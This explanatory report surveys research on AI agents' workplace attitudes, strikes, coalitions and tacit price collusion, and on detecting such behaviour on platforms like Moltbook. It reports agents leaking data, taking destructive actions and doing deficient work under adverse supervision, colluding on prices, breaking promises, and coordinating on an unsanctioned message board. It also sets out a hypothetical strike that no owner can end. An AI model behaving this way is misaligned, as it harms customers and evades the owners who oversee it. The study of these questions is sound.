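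Grinding work made the agents slightly more critical of the system, moving average answers by 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. The largest standardised effect was for Sonnet, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers) of −0.6. Researchers usually call an effect of that size medium to large. If Sonnet's answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen grinding session would show less faith in the system than a randomly chosen light session about two times in three, compared with one in two if the work made no difference.

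The two measures are consistent because the answers hardly varied. If Sonnet's average moved by 0.3 of a point, an effect size of 0.6 implies a standard deviation of only half a point. Sessions with the same model tend to produce similar answers, so a small shift stands out. The shift may still be too small to change what an agent does.

Responses to "Society needs radical restructuring" changed more than responses to any other statement about legitimacy. Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to say that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed none of these additional changes. When the researchers asked the agents for tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that most distinguished agents with grinding work from the others.

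Unequal pay and a rude manager made no big difference, even when a coin flip had decided the pay. This does not fit well with the simplest explanation, that agents react to unfair treatment as a person would. Some of the coverage obscured this result. ThePrint reported that "mistreated" agents had turned to Marxism and demanded collective bargaining rights, but the experiment measured agreement with survey statements, not demands made to the manager. The experiment also cannot show that overwork itself caused the shift, because the grinding condition combined extra work with wrong and unexplained rejections, and either could have been responsible.

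### Notes to later agents

An attitude can sustain a dispute only if it lasts beyond a single session. Many agents now save notes on what they have learned and read them in later sessions. In a follow-up with 320 sessions, Hall, Imas and Nguyen asked agents to write a short note for a future version of themselves that would work in a different setting. They then gave the notes to new agents doing the light work. On average, the new agents who read notes from grinding sessions also became more critical of the system. The researchers call this result preliminary because the follow-up was small.

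The notes almost always described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics. In one, a Gemini agent told its successor to remember "the feeling of having no voice" and to look for "mechanisms of recourse or dialogue", but to simply carry out the task if there were none. So a complaint can pass from one agent to the next without any plan to refuse work.

The main objection is that the agents were playing a role. They learned from human writing, which includes many complaints about work. When a model reads a transcript in which a manager keeps rejecting good work, it may continue the text as a disgruntled employee would. Hall, Imas and Nguyen largely accept this explanation and say they aren't claiming that the agents are conscious. They reply that a role can still have consequences if the agent playing it also decides an insurance claim, shortlists job applicants or arbitrates a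 commercial dispute.

That reply works only if the role affects decisions as well as survey answers, which their experiment didn't test. They also found signs in some agents' writing that those agents knew they were in a study. Hall told Gilson in June 2026 (*A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*) that the overworked agents had adopted the persona of a typical Reddit user who is sceptical of American capitalism. He said the team still wanted to connect this to behaviour, for example by checking whether an agent with such attitudes summarises the news differently.

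### What agents do under bad supervision

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by another team, placed agents in simulated workplaces and recorded their behaviour. The researchers wrote 210 tasks and ran each one under 16 sets of working conditions with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The conditions varied the supervisor's messages, the messages from other agents, and the worker's stored memories. AI judges, which the researchers had checked against human ratings, looked for three kinds of harm: leaking information, destructive actions, and deficient work (including wrong, slow or poor work).

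When the supervisor was adverse instead of supportive, the share of runs with deficient work rose by 34.7 percentage points, with increases in all six models. Leaks rose by 46.8 points and destructive actions by 45.9. The adverse supervisor also told agents to skip checks, disclose restricted material and carry out risky operations, while the supportive one told them to follow procedures. Simple obedience would therefore produce much of the same pattern, even though the pattern resembles the retaliation that psychologists find among badly treated employees.

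The memory conditions are closer to the notes in Hall, Imas and Nguyen's follow-up. In these conditions, the researchers gave some agents memories that contained resentment, suspicion of others' motives, or precedents for acting first and doing sloppy work. Deficient work was 33.4 points more common among these agents than among those whose memories encouraged caution. This shows that stored text can affect how well an agent works, but not that resentment was the cause, since a precedent for sloppy work may be enough.

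When agents with bad memories also got a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues, deficient work became 16.2 points more common, again in all six models. This counts directly against a human explanation, because a resentful employee would be unlikely to work worse when treated more kindly. Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents don't experience injustice or retaliate in the human sense, and that similar behaviour can come from different processes.

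Their study still leaves out withdrawal from work, the behaviour most relevant to a strike. They adapted a standard list of harmful conduct by employees, but dropped withdrawal because they tied it to attendance and working hours. The supervisor also represented a human user, so even an open refusal wouldn't have been a dispute between AI agents alone.

### Six agents that need work to keep running

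Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put agents on both sides. They ran 24 separate simulated worlds, each with six initially identical agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent had to keep its stock of energy above zero, and its energy changed according to this rule:

new energy = old energy − 3 per day − 0.08 per model call + pay for completed tasks + energy received − energy given away

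Each agent began with 38 units of energy and stopped participating if it ran out. Each day, for up to 25 days, the agents could attempt three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units. A program checked the answers, and only correct ones created new energy. The agents could also send messages, vote, run for office and give energy to one another.

Work was scarce and hard. In the main experiment, the agents solved only 62 puzzles across 12 worlds, or about five per world. They each made about 23 model calls per day. Together with the daily charge, these calls cost almost 5 units, so an agent with no income would run out of units on the eighth day. Agents lasted 11 days on average.

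The main experiment compared two versions of an election. In the Allocator version, the winner decided who got the day's tasks. In the Figurehead version, agents campaigned and voted in the same way, but the system assigned the tasks at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for the number of tasks each agent had received so far and one for its current energy. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything.

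Inequality was 0.085 higher when the winner controlled the work (0.122 higher for GPT and 0.047 for DeepSeek). To check whether chance could explain this difference, Zhang and Shang tried all 400 ways of relabelling the worlds within each model family. A difference at least this large appeared in 2.5 per cent of them (p = 0.025), which only just met the threshold they had set in advance.

Most of the gap was in energy (0.149), and little was in the number of tasks (0.020). Winners gave themselves more of the work. But with an elected allocator, tasks went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest period an agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter on average.

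One exchange from these experiments comes close to a labour dispute, because two agents, A4 and A5, quarrelled over access to work. A5 asked for A4's vote and promised A4 one of the three task slots, with first pick of the type of task. A5 won, then gave the tasks to A2, A6 and A1. It later admitted breaking the promise.

But A5 did not need A4's work. Each puzzle paid the agent that solved it, and A5 took no share, so A4 would mostly have harmed itself by refusing tasks. Its leverage over A5 was its vote at the next election. A labour dispute would be more likely if the allocator earned something from every task the others completed.

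### When energy had consequences and when it did not

Zhang and Shang also ran one world with no productive tasks. Its six agents sent 76 public messages and 7 private ones and chose packages of public resources, but gave no energy to one another. All six stopped because they reached a limit on model calls, not because they ran out of energy. In the 12 worlds with tasks, agents made 86 energy transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that had too little energy for the next daily deduction, and 32 of the 34 gave the recipient enough to cover it.

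Zhang and Shang conclude that exchange needed productive work, but their evidence is limited. The single world without tasks had no transfers, and neither did two of the 12 worlds with tasks, so the same reasons could explain all three.

In four further worlds, agents could still see their energy balances and transfer energy, but running out had no effect. They made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in four matching worlds, and no transfers that kept another agent going, compared with 12. The agents still competed for tasks. They made 36 promises of access to work, kept 9 of them, and held 89 contested elections.

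This suggests that agents may argue about the distribution of work even when their survival doesn't depend on it. But all the agents in the symbolic worlds lasted the full 25 days, so they had more time for promises and elections. Nearly all of the fall in transfers came from the two GPT worlds, and all of the increase in promises came from the two DeepSeek worlds. By contrast, removing the instruction to survive from the agents' prompts made little difference to how often they kept one another alive.

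### 500 agents refuse to work for less than 40 credits

None of these cases shows agents withholding work from an AI manager until it improves their terms. A hypothetical case shows what such a strike would require. Suppose an AI manager sells results to customers for 50 credits each. It pays 500 agents 30 credits per task, and each task uses 20 credits' worth of computing. Each agent does ten tasks a day. One morning, all 500 refuse to work for less than 40 credits per task.

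Every day of refusal costs the manager's side 100,000 credits in lost profit and the agents' side 50,000. At 40 credits, 50,000 credits a day would move from the manager's side to the agents'. If the contract with the customers has 30 days left, the manager does better to hold out if it expects the refusal to collapse within 15 days. If it can start 500 new agents that afternoon, it has no reason to negotiate.

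Whether this is a labour dispute depends on who keeps the agents' earnings and who can order them back to work.

| Who keeps the earnings | Who can end the refusal | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The company that also owns the manager | That company | A fault or an internal pricing problem |
| A second company that owns all 500 agents | The second company | A supplier holding out for a higher price |
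| 500 separate owners | Each owner, for one agent | A joint refusal by 500 businesses |
| The agents, to buy computing for themselves | The owners, who choose not to | An AI-only dispute that people tolerate |
| The agents, to buy computing for themselves | Nobody | An AI-only dispute that people can't directly end |

If one company owns everything, higher pay only moves credits between its own accounts. But the refusal costs the company 150,000 credits a day, because it loses the 50 credits each customer pays and saves only the 20 for computing. The company would change the agents' instructions and restart them, though it might first want to check whether the tasks had begun to use more computing than the 30 credits covered. If so, the agents would be reporting a real problem.

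If the agents have 500 owners, each credit benefits one of them, but the refusal to work is hard to keep up. An agent that returns to work earns its owner 100 credits a day while the others earn nothing, and it also gets the higher rate if the others win. The owners might therefore require each agent to put down a deposit that it loses if it accepts less than 40 credits. Legally, this would be an arrangement among businesses, which may raise antitrust problems.

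The case starts to resemble a labour dispute among AI agents only when the agents use the earnings themselves. Even then, they control the money only as long as the wallets' owners allow it. The manager also needs some freedom to change the pay, because if a person has capped it at 30 credits, the agents' dispute is really with that person.

The last row fits the definition best and would also worry people most. If 500 agents can pay for their own computing and nobody can order them back to work, the loss of control matters much more than how much they are paid.

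### Why US labour law would not protect the refusal

The main US law on strikes in private companies is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. An employer may not dismiss them for it, and one that does must usually give them back their jobs and pay the wages they lost.

An AI agent is not an employee under the National Labor Relations Act. In *NLRB v. Town & Country Electric* (1995), the Supreme Court relied on the ordinary meaning of "employee", a person who works for another in return for pay. An agent is not a legal person, so it can't accept a job or own its wages. If a court ordered back pay, the money would have to go to the agent's owner. Legally, an owner who tells an agent to resume work is changing the settings of a program.

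Legal personhood alone would not change this. A cleaning company is a legal person and works for money, but its customers hire it as a contractor, not an employee. Congress excluded independent contractors from the Act in 1947, so the 500 owners probably couldn't use it either. To protect the agents, Congress would have to amend the Act's definition of "employee" to include them.

Even that might not help the agents much. Since the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay. Human strikers still have some leverage because finding and training 500 replacements takes time, but a manager that can copy a working agent can replace 500 striking agents almost at once.

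The Act could matter if people were behind the refusal. For example, employees who supervise the 500 agents might pause them to get a raise for themselves. A court would then look at what the employees did, including whether they had merely stopped working or had interfered with their employer's property, and would treat the agents as part of the equipment.

### Should agents have a way to complain?

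Owners could still give agents a grievance channel, meaning a way to report a problem with their work to someone who can fix it. This need not include a right to stop working or to bargain.

The best argument for letting agents report complaints is that some complaints would be useful to the owner. In Hall, Imas and Nguyen's grinding condition, the manager kept rejecting adequate summaries. In a real company, that would point to a broken review process. An agent that could report "rejected five times, no reason given" would help its owner find the fault and stop paying for pointless revisions. It would also be useful for an agent to report that its tasks cost 35 credits and bring in 30.

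A reporting channel might also bring complaints into the open. Hall, Imas and Nguyen warn that owners are unlikely to read the notes that agents write for later agents, because people don't normally use those notes. An agent that can report a problem to a person may have less reason to put it in a note. But it could easily do both, so the owner would still have to check the notes.

Some people would add the moral argument that if agents could suffer from their working conditions, a complaint might be one of the few signs of it. These experiments don't show that agents can suffer, and the Moltbook posts show how easily agents use the language of suffering and exploitation when the setting encourages it.

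One problem with a grievance channel is that a form asking about unfair treatment may lead a model to write like an unfairly treated worker, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Copies of the same model could also send the same complaint hundreds of times. If the 500 agents did 5,000 tasks a day between them and complained about 1 per cent, a person who needed six minutes for each complaint would spend five hours a day reading them.

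Other people could also exploit complaints. An owner could instruct an agent to complain whenever this might raise the agent's pay, and an attacker could hide instructions in a complaint, particularly if another AI model reads it first. A channel for negotiating about shutdown or replacement could also make owners slower to turn off an agent that is doing harm.

These objections are much stronger against a right to bargain than against a simple fault report. An agent could fill in a form with facts its owner can check, such as the task number, the number of rejections, the reason given and the computing used. Software could combine identical reports, and a person could read a sample. The owner could still stop or replace the agent at any time.

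Researchers could test such a form by repeating the grinding condition and giving the form to half of the agents. In some sessions the manager would reject good work, and in others it would correctly reject bad work. If agents complained equally often in both, their complaints would be of little help in judging the manager. If they complained mainly when the manager rejected good work, the form would be useful to the owner, whatever the agents' attitudes were. Researchers could also compare the notes and the quality of the later summaries from agents with and without the form.

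## Coalitions of agents

To hold out for 40 credits, the 500 agents would need a way to stop one another from going back to work. A coalition is a group of agents that coordinate towards a shared end and can hold members to it. Coordination is collusion when the members are supposed to compete and it harms the people they deal with, for example by raising prices.

Suppose ten companies sell weather forecasts through AI agents, and one morning all ten agents raise their price from 30 to 40 cents. The agents could have formed a coalition, but a customer would see the same price rise under three other explanations.

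The ten agents may be copies of one model that read the same news about computing costs and drew the same conclusion. An investigator could rerun the morning in a simulation where no agent sees the other nine prices. If all ten still charge 40 cents, they didn't need to see one another's prices to arrive at that price. The investigator could also move one seller back to 30 cents and watch how the others respond. In a coalition, their response would leave that seller with less profit than if it had stayed at 40 cents. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) applies this standard to learning agents and points out that prices alone can't show whether a group meets it.

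One parent company might own all ten sellers and have ordered the increase. The parent could then end it with a single instruction, and no agent would need to punish another. Agents with one owner can still form a coalition if they coordinate against the owner's wishes. About 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents may have done this in July 2026 when, according to the evaluation group METR, they exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

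People at the ten companies might also have agreed on 40 cents and told their agents to charge it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls this the messenger category of algorithmic collusion, in which people stay in control and software carries out or monitors their cartel. To test for this, the investigator could restart each agent with a plain instruction to maximise its own company's profit. If the price falls to 30 cents and stays there, the old instructions were probably keeping it high. If the agents raise it back to 40 cents, they didn't need a human agreement to reach that price, although people may have made one anyway.

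### When a coalition holds

Economists study enforcement with a repeated pricing game. Two sellers each set a price in every period. If both keep it high, each earns 10 per period. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 in that period. The rival then drops to the competitive price permanently, and each earns 4 per period. Economists call this threat a grim trigger.

Let d, the discount factor, be what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth now. It is below 1 because sellers prefer money sooner, and because the market might close or an owner might replace the agent before the next period. Keeping the price high forever is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1−d). Undercutting is worth 18 now and 4 in every later period. The high price is therefore stable if

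10/(1−d) ≥ 18 + 4d/(1−d)

Multiplying both sides by 1−d gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14d, so d must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57, for the coalition to hold. At d = 0.8, cooperating is worth 50 and undercutting is worth 34. At d = 0.5, cooperating is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 22, so the coalition breaks down.

This assumes that the rival reacts after one period. If it takes five, the undercutter earns 18 five times, the condition becomes d⁵ ≥ 4/7, and d must be at least 0.89. Software that checks competitors' prices every minute keeps the delay short. It also allows periods as short as a minute, in which money loses hardly any value, so d moves close to 1.

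Memory matters because a rival has to keep punishing an undercutter for more than one period to deter undercutting. Undercutting brings in an extra 8 at first, and each period of punishment costs the undercutter 6. If the rival forgives or forgets after one period, the threat won't deter undercutting, however patient the sellers are. Two periods are enough if d is at least about 0.76. Persistent notes would help an agent keep punishing after a restart, though a fresh agent that can read the market's price history might not need them.

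Shared weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, affect which payoffs are possible. If two copies get the same input and always make the same choice, neither can earn 18 by undercutting the other, and they earn either 10 each or 4 each. A copy that took this into account would therefore keep the price high at any d. But nothing would hold it to that price, so the two would be acting alike without forming a coalition. In practice, copies have different instructions and histories and often choose differently.

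A high d makes the high price possible, but it is also stable for two sellers to always charge the competitive price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, stress that the theory doesn't predict which outcome a given learning process will reach. Researchers have to run the agents to find out.

### What pricing agents do

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error what each possible price is worth in each situation. The programs couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to cooperation. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), they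 needed about a million periods to learn this, which would take 114 years if prices changed once an hour.

A new audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), casts doubt on the role of the punishment. Its 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents charged prices about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The punishment pattern appeared again, but in 1,023 of the pairs at least one agent could have earned more by behaving differently. Later work by Calvano and colleagues, described in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), calls collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high price, and spurious if the programs have failed to find a profitable way to undercut each other. By that standard, the collusion in nearly all of these pairs looks at least partly spurious.

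Language models don't need such long practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. It was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of retaliation or price wars, and it couldn't send messages. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92.

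Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods when the prompt noted that lower prices usually increase sales volume. They were significantly higher, and sometimes exceeded the monopoly level, when the prompt repeated the importance of profit. In February 2026, the researchers retested the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79.

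To find out why, the researchers reset the GPT-4 simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than in the original run. Inserting a plan to undercut had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the agents' written plans influence their prices, and that concern about retaliation helps to keep prices up.

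The evidence that the agents retaliate is weaker. With the profit prompt, when one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next period. With the undercutting prompt, it was about a fifth of a cent lower. That may be too little to make undercutting unprofitable, and a correlation in observed prices can't establish whether the agents are retaliating.

Bichler and colleagues used a more competitive market, in which products are identical and all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Most standard learning programs end up pricing near cost in such a market. Language-model agents that saw the full price history and set a price every period could keep prices well above cost. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and chose the probability of charging each price every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards the competitive price.

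Further tests, in a market where the products differed, suggested that the information given to the agents accounted for most of the difference in prices. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change, though each version had only five runs and the results varied widely. Agents that saw full histories and the rival's prices wrote about the rival in 96 to 99 per cent of their notes, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for agents that saw summaries and no rival prices.

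The agents that kept prices high were not always good at deterring undercutting. One standard learning program priced just below one of these agents and took 71 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 periods. The agent abandoned its high price only after about 200 periods.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers themselves, using DeepSeek-R1 models.

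| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% if the program had stopped learning, 8% if not |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |

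The result for the short-sighted agent fits the repeated game, because such an agent has a low d. The peak at three sellers is harder to explain. Fish and colleagues saw no effect when they told agents to prefer earlier to later profit. But their prompt didn't say how strong the preference should be, whereas Keppo and colleagues changed the period over which agents had to maximise profit.

Few studies cover real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins only if all the local competitors used them. Real agents may also be able to write to one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs in which competing agents run vending machines for a year and can exchange emails. Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs experiment in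 which models used such communication to collude.

### Why agents struggle to write software together

Agents have done much worse when they had to build something together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks for pairs of agents. The two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program, working in separate workspaces, and could message each other at any time. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. In a test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30 with four.

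Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what values the code should use. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and blamed 32 per cent on agents that hadn't done what they promised, and another 42 per cent on agents that ignored work their partners had announced. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warns that a planned edit will cause a conflict, and its partner replies that it will make the edit in full.

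Newer results suggest that better organisation can remove much of this weakness. In *Relic* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks alone, 13 as an ordinary pair and 28 as a pair organised by the Relic system. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate roles, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 37.8 per cent in a team and 35.6 per cent alone. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests planning for teams of robots. Average success fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four, but the strongest models' success rates stayed fairly stable.

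Keeping prices high is simpler than writing software together. A pricing agent chooses one number, usually sees its rival's number soon after, and has hundreds of chances to adjust. Programming partners must make many details fit together without seeing each other's work. CooperBench therefore gives little reason to expect agents to fail at keeping prices high, and the pricing experiments don't show that agents could run a complicated organisation.

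A strike for 40 credits has features of both. The demand is a single number that every agent can check, but 500 agents would have to keep a costly promise. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, five sellers were already too many to keep prices high. Agents have also broken promises when they had a reason to, as in the votes-for-work deals in Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds.

### Competition law and the missing agreement

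The main US law against cartels, the Sherman Act of 1890, requires an agreement. Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, argues that it should make no difference that pricing software is a tool rather than a competitor. Linklaters' *Agentic AI* explains that firms don't break the law merely by behaving alike without an agreement, and that such behaviour is hard to distinguish from illegal signalling through prices.

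Suppose two shop owners each tell an agent to maximise profit, and the agents reach a high price by reacting to each other. Customers pay as much as they would to a cartel, but no person has agreed to anything. The owners may even have tried to avoid collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it assured them it would not.

A court might find that an agreement existed if the agents had exchanged messages promising to keep prices up, since contract law already binds owners to deals their agents make. Mondaq's *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination for the Digital Age* reported in late 2025 that no case had yet tested decisions by AI agents.

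Authorities have concentrated on software and data that competitors share. The US Department of Justice argues that joint use of a pricing algorithm can be illegal even without proof of harm, according to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*. Its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information sharing. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether hotel chains had shared sensitive information through a data analytics tool, according to Baker McKenzie's *Global Antitrust Enforcement Priorities*. The CMA accepts in *AI and collusion* (2026) that advanced systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate without human intent.

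In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the Department of Justice, said that algorithms were not beyond the reach of criminal law. But Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* reports him as saying that prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed. The department also pays whistleblowers for information. Its first reward, $1 million, went to someone who had exposed bid-rigging in online used-vehicle auctions (DLA Piper, 2026). Such rewards are less likely to help if no employee knows what the agents are doing.

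Two US states have passed narrower laws. New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them, and since January 2026 California has banned using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Both laws deal with tools that several competitors share, so they probably do not cover separate agents that only react to each other's public prices.

### A strike by agents as a cartel of their owners

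If the 500 agents have separate owners, a joint refusal to work for less than 40 credits looks like price-fixing by 500 businesses. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered a similar refusal by lawyers in private practice in Washington, who had stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The Court treated this as illegal price-fixing, even though the lawyers said they were trying to improve the defence of poor clients.

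Employees can usually strike without breaking antitrust law because Congress exempted them. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce" and protects unions that pursue their members' legitimate aims. An agent's owner sells the use of a program, not human labour. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that the exemption could cover jockeys in Puerto Rico even if they were independent contractors. But the jockeys wanted more pay for their own labour, so the ruling would be of little help to owners whose software does the work.

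The owners' best defence might be that they never agreed with one another. If each owner told its agent only to earn as much as possible, and the agents organised the refusal themselves, a prosecutor would have the same difficulty proving an agreement as when agents coordinate prices. Proving one would be much easier if the owners had required deposits to enforce the refusal. If one company owned all 500 agents, there would be no competitors to agree with one another.

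### Comparing the remedies

Legislators could make owners liable for collusive prices even if the owners didn't intend them, which would give careful owners a reason to test their agents before using them. Fish and colleagues quote Glad, who takes a similar view of compliance and rejects "the model did it" as an excuse. But the price also depends on the other seller's agent. An agent can price competitively in every test and still keep prices high against a particular rival, and a small shop can't run tests with agents it doesn't own.

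A ban on messages between competitors' agents would make explicit deals harder, but it would have changed nothing in Fish and colleagues' experiment, where the agents learned about each other only through prices. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that hiding competitors' prices from agents would be more effective. But customers need to see prices, and an agent that can't see a rival's prices can't deliberately undercut them. Limiting agents' access to private data, such as competitors' sales or planned prices, would cause fewer problems because shoppers don't use that information.

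Rules could also encourage competitors to use different systems. Keppo and colleagues found that prices stayed close to the competitive level when a language model faced a Q-learning program. Two language models of different sizes, however, kept prices high because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the two agents had different prompts. A rule that only required different models might therefore achieve little. Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would make firms' pricing objectives more alike, for example by giving them the same discount rate.

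An outcome-based rule would apply whenever prices stayed too far above the competitive level, regardless of how they got there. It is the only one of these remedies that needs no evidence about intentions, messages or models. However, a regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which researchers can calculate because they wrote the demand formula themselves. A high price might also reflect a shortage or a better product. MLex (2026) reports that a speaker at a Washington forum in March 2026 doubted it would be easy even to distinguish algorithms that set prices reasonably from those that take other firms' prices into account.

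The right remedy also depends on what keeps the price high. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes an intervention against collusion sustained by threats of punishment. It would do less for agents that have not discovered a profitable price cut, which might only need to try lower prices more often. A regulator could look for the cause by running the firms' agents in a simulated market and cutting one seller's price. The simulation would need the instructions, price histories and update schedules that the firms use, because Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model can price high in one setup and competitively in another.

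## How people would detect and interpret what agents do among themselves

Before rerunning pricing agents in a simulated market, a regulator would need to know what the real agents had done and on whose instructions. Anyone trying to understand a dispute or coalition among agents has to work out what happened, who or what caused it, and what it means.

Suppose ten agents that sell weather forecasts all stop serving the same delivery company one morning.

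| Question | Main evidence | What it could show here |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Payment and action logs | The agents received the company's requests and turned them down |
| Who or what caused it? | Provenance records | An owner ordered the refusal, or one agent proposed it to the others |
| What does it mean? | Controlled changes to the agents' situation | The agents serve the company again once it pays an overdue bill |

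Payment logs would show only that sales had stopped. An action log, which lists the messages an agent received and the steps it took, would also show whether the agent had refused or broken down. Provenance is the record of who or what caused an agent's action, including any human instruction.

An investigator can test why the forecast agents refused to serve the company by running copies of them with one thing changed, as in the reruns of the pricing agents. If the copies serve the company once it has paid its bill, the original agents were probably refusing it credit. If the copies serve the company once the investigator deletes a message from a rival's agent, that message probably caused the refusal.

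### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook?

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, in late January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model work on its owner's computer. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents five days after Schlicht began work on it.

That number is a poor measure of how many people or active agents were involved. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database. Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. The archive that Xu and colleagues exported in April contains posts and comments from 103,408 agents. By May, after Meta had bought the site, Moltbook listed more than 200,000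 "human-verified" agents.

Wiz also found that the site exposed its users' credentials, so anyone with some technical skill could have posted as any agent. Nagli could also edit existing posts. Moltbook fixed these faults after Wiz reported them, but the name on a post from the site's first days is weak evidence of who wrote it.

Some people impersonated agents or invented posts. In *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander describes an account that was passed off as xAI's model Grok until a person admitted to setting it up. Platformer reports that many of the most popular screenshots were fake, including one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people also bypassed the site's checks to send spam.

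Much of the text probably came from AI models. Alexander connected his own agent, and it wrote posts similar to the others. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one every three and a half minutes around the clock. No person types at that rate for two weeks, though a person may have written the program that produced the posts.

An owner can also shape a post without writing it. *When Agents Talk* describes the files in which owners set out beliefs, personality and posting rules for their Moltbook agents. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how much these files matter by running 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and changing one part of the set-up at a time.

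An agent instructed in its personality file to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one set up as an explainer averaged 261 and the default agent averaged 92. When the researchers changed the model instead, the averages ranged from 96 to 216 words. They ran only one agent for each version, so some of the differences may come from what each agent happened to read, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 9 and 261.

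Based on interviews with owners, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports that they influenced their agents mostly through the material, direction and limits they gave them, rather than by controlling individual posts. One agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". It is therefore often a mistake to hold only the person or only the agent responsible for a post, because the owner may have chosen the politics while the agent chose the words.

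### How much of Moltbook was autonomous?

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which should make its posts less regular.

For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 12 hours and 3.7 hours have the same average but give more than 1.2.

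Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral themes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Separately, four spam accounts had produced 32 per cent of all comments.

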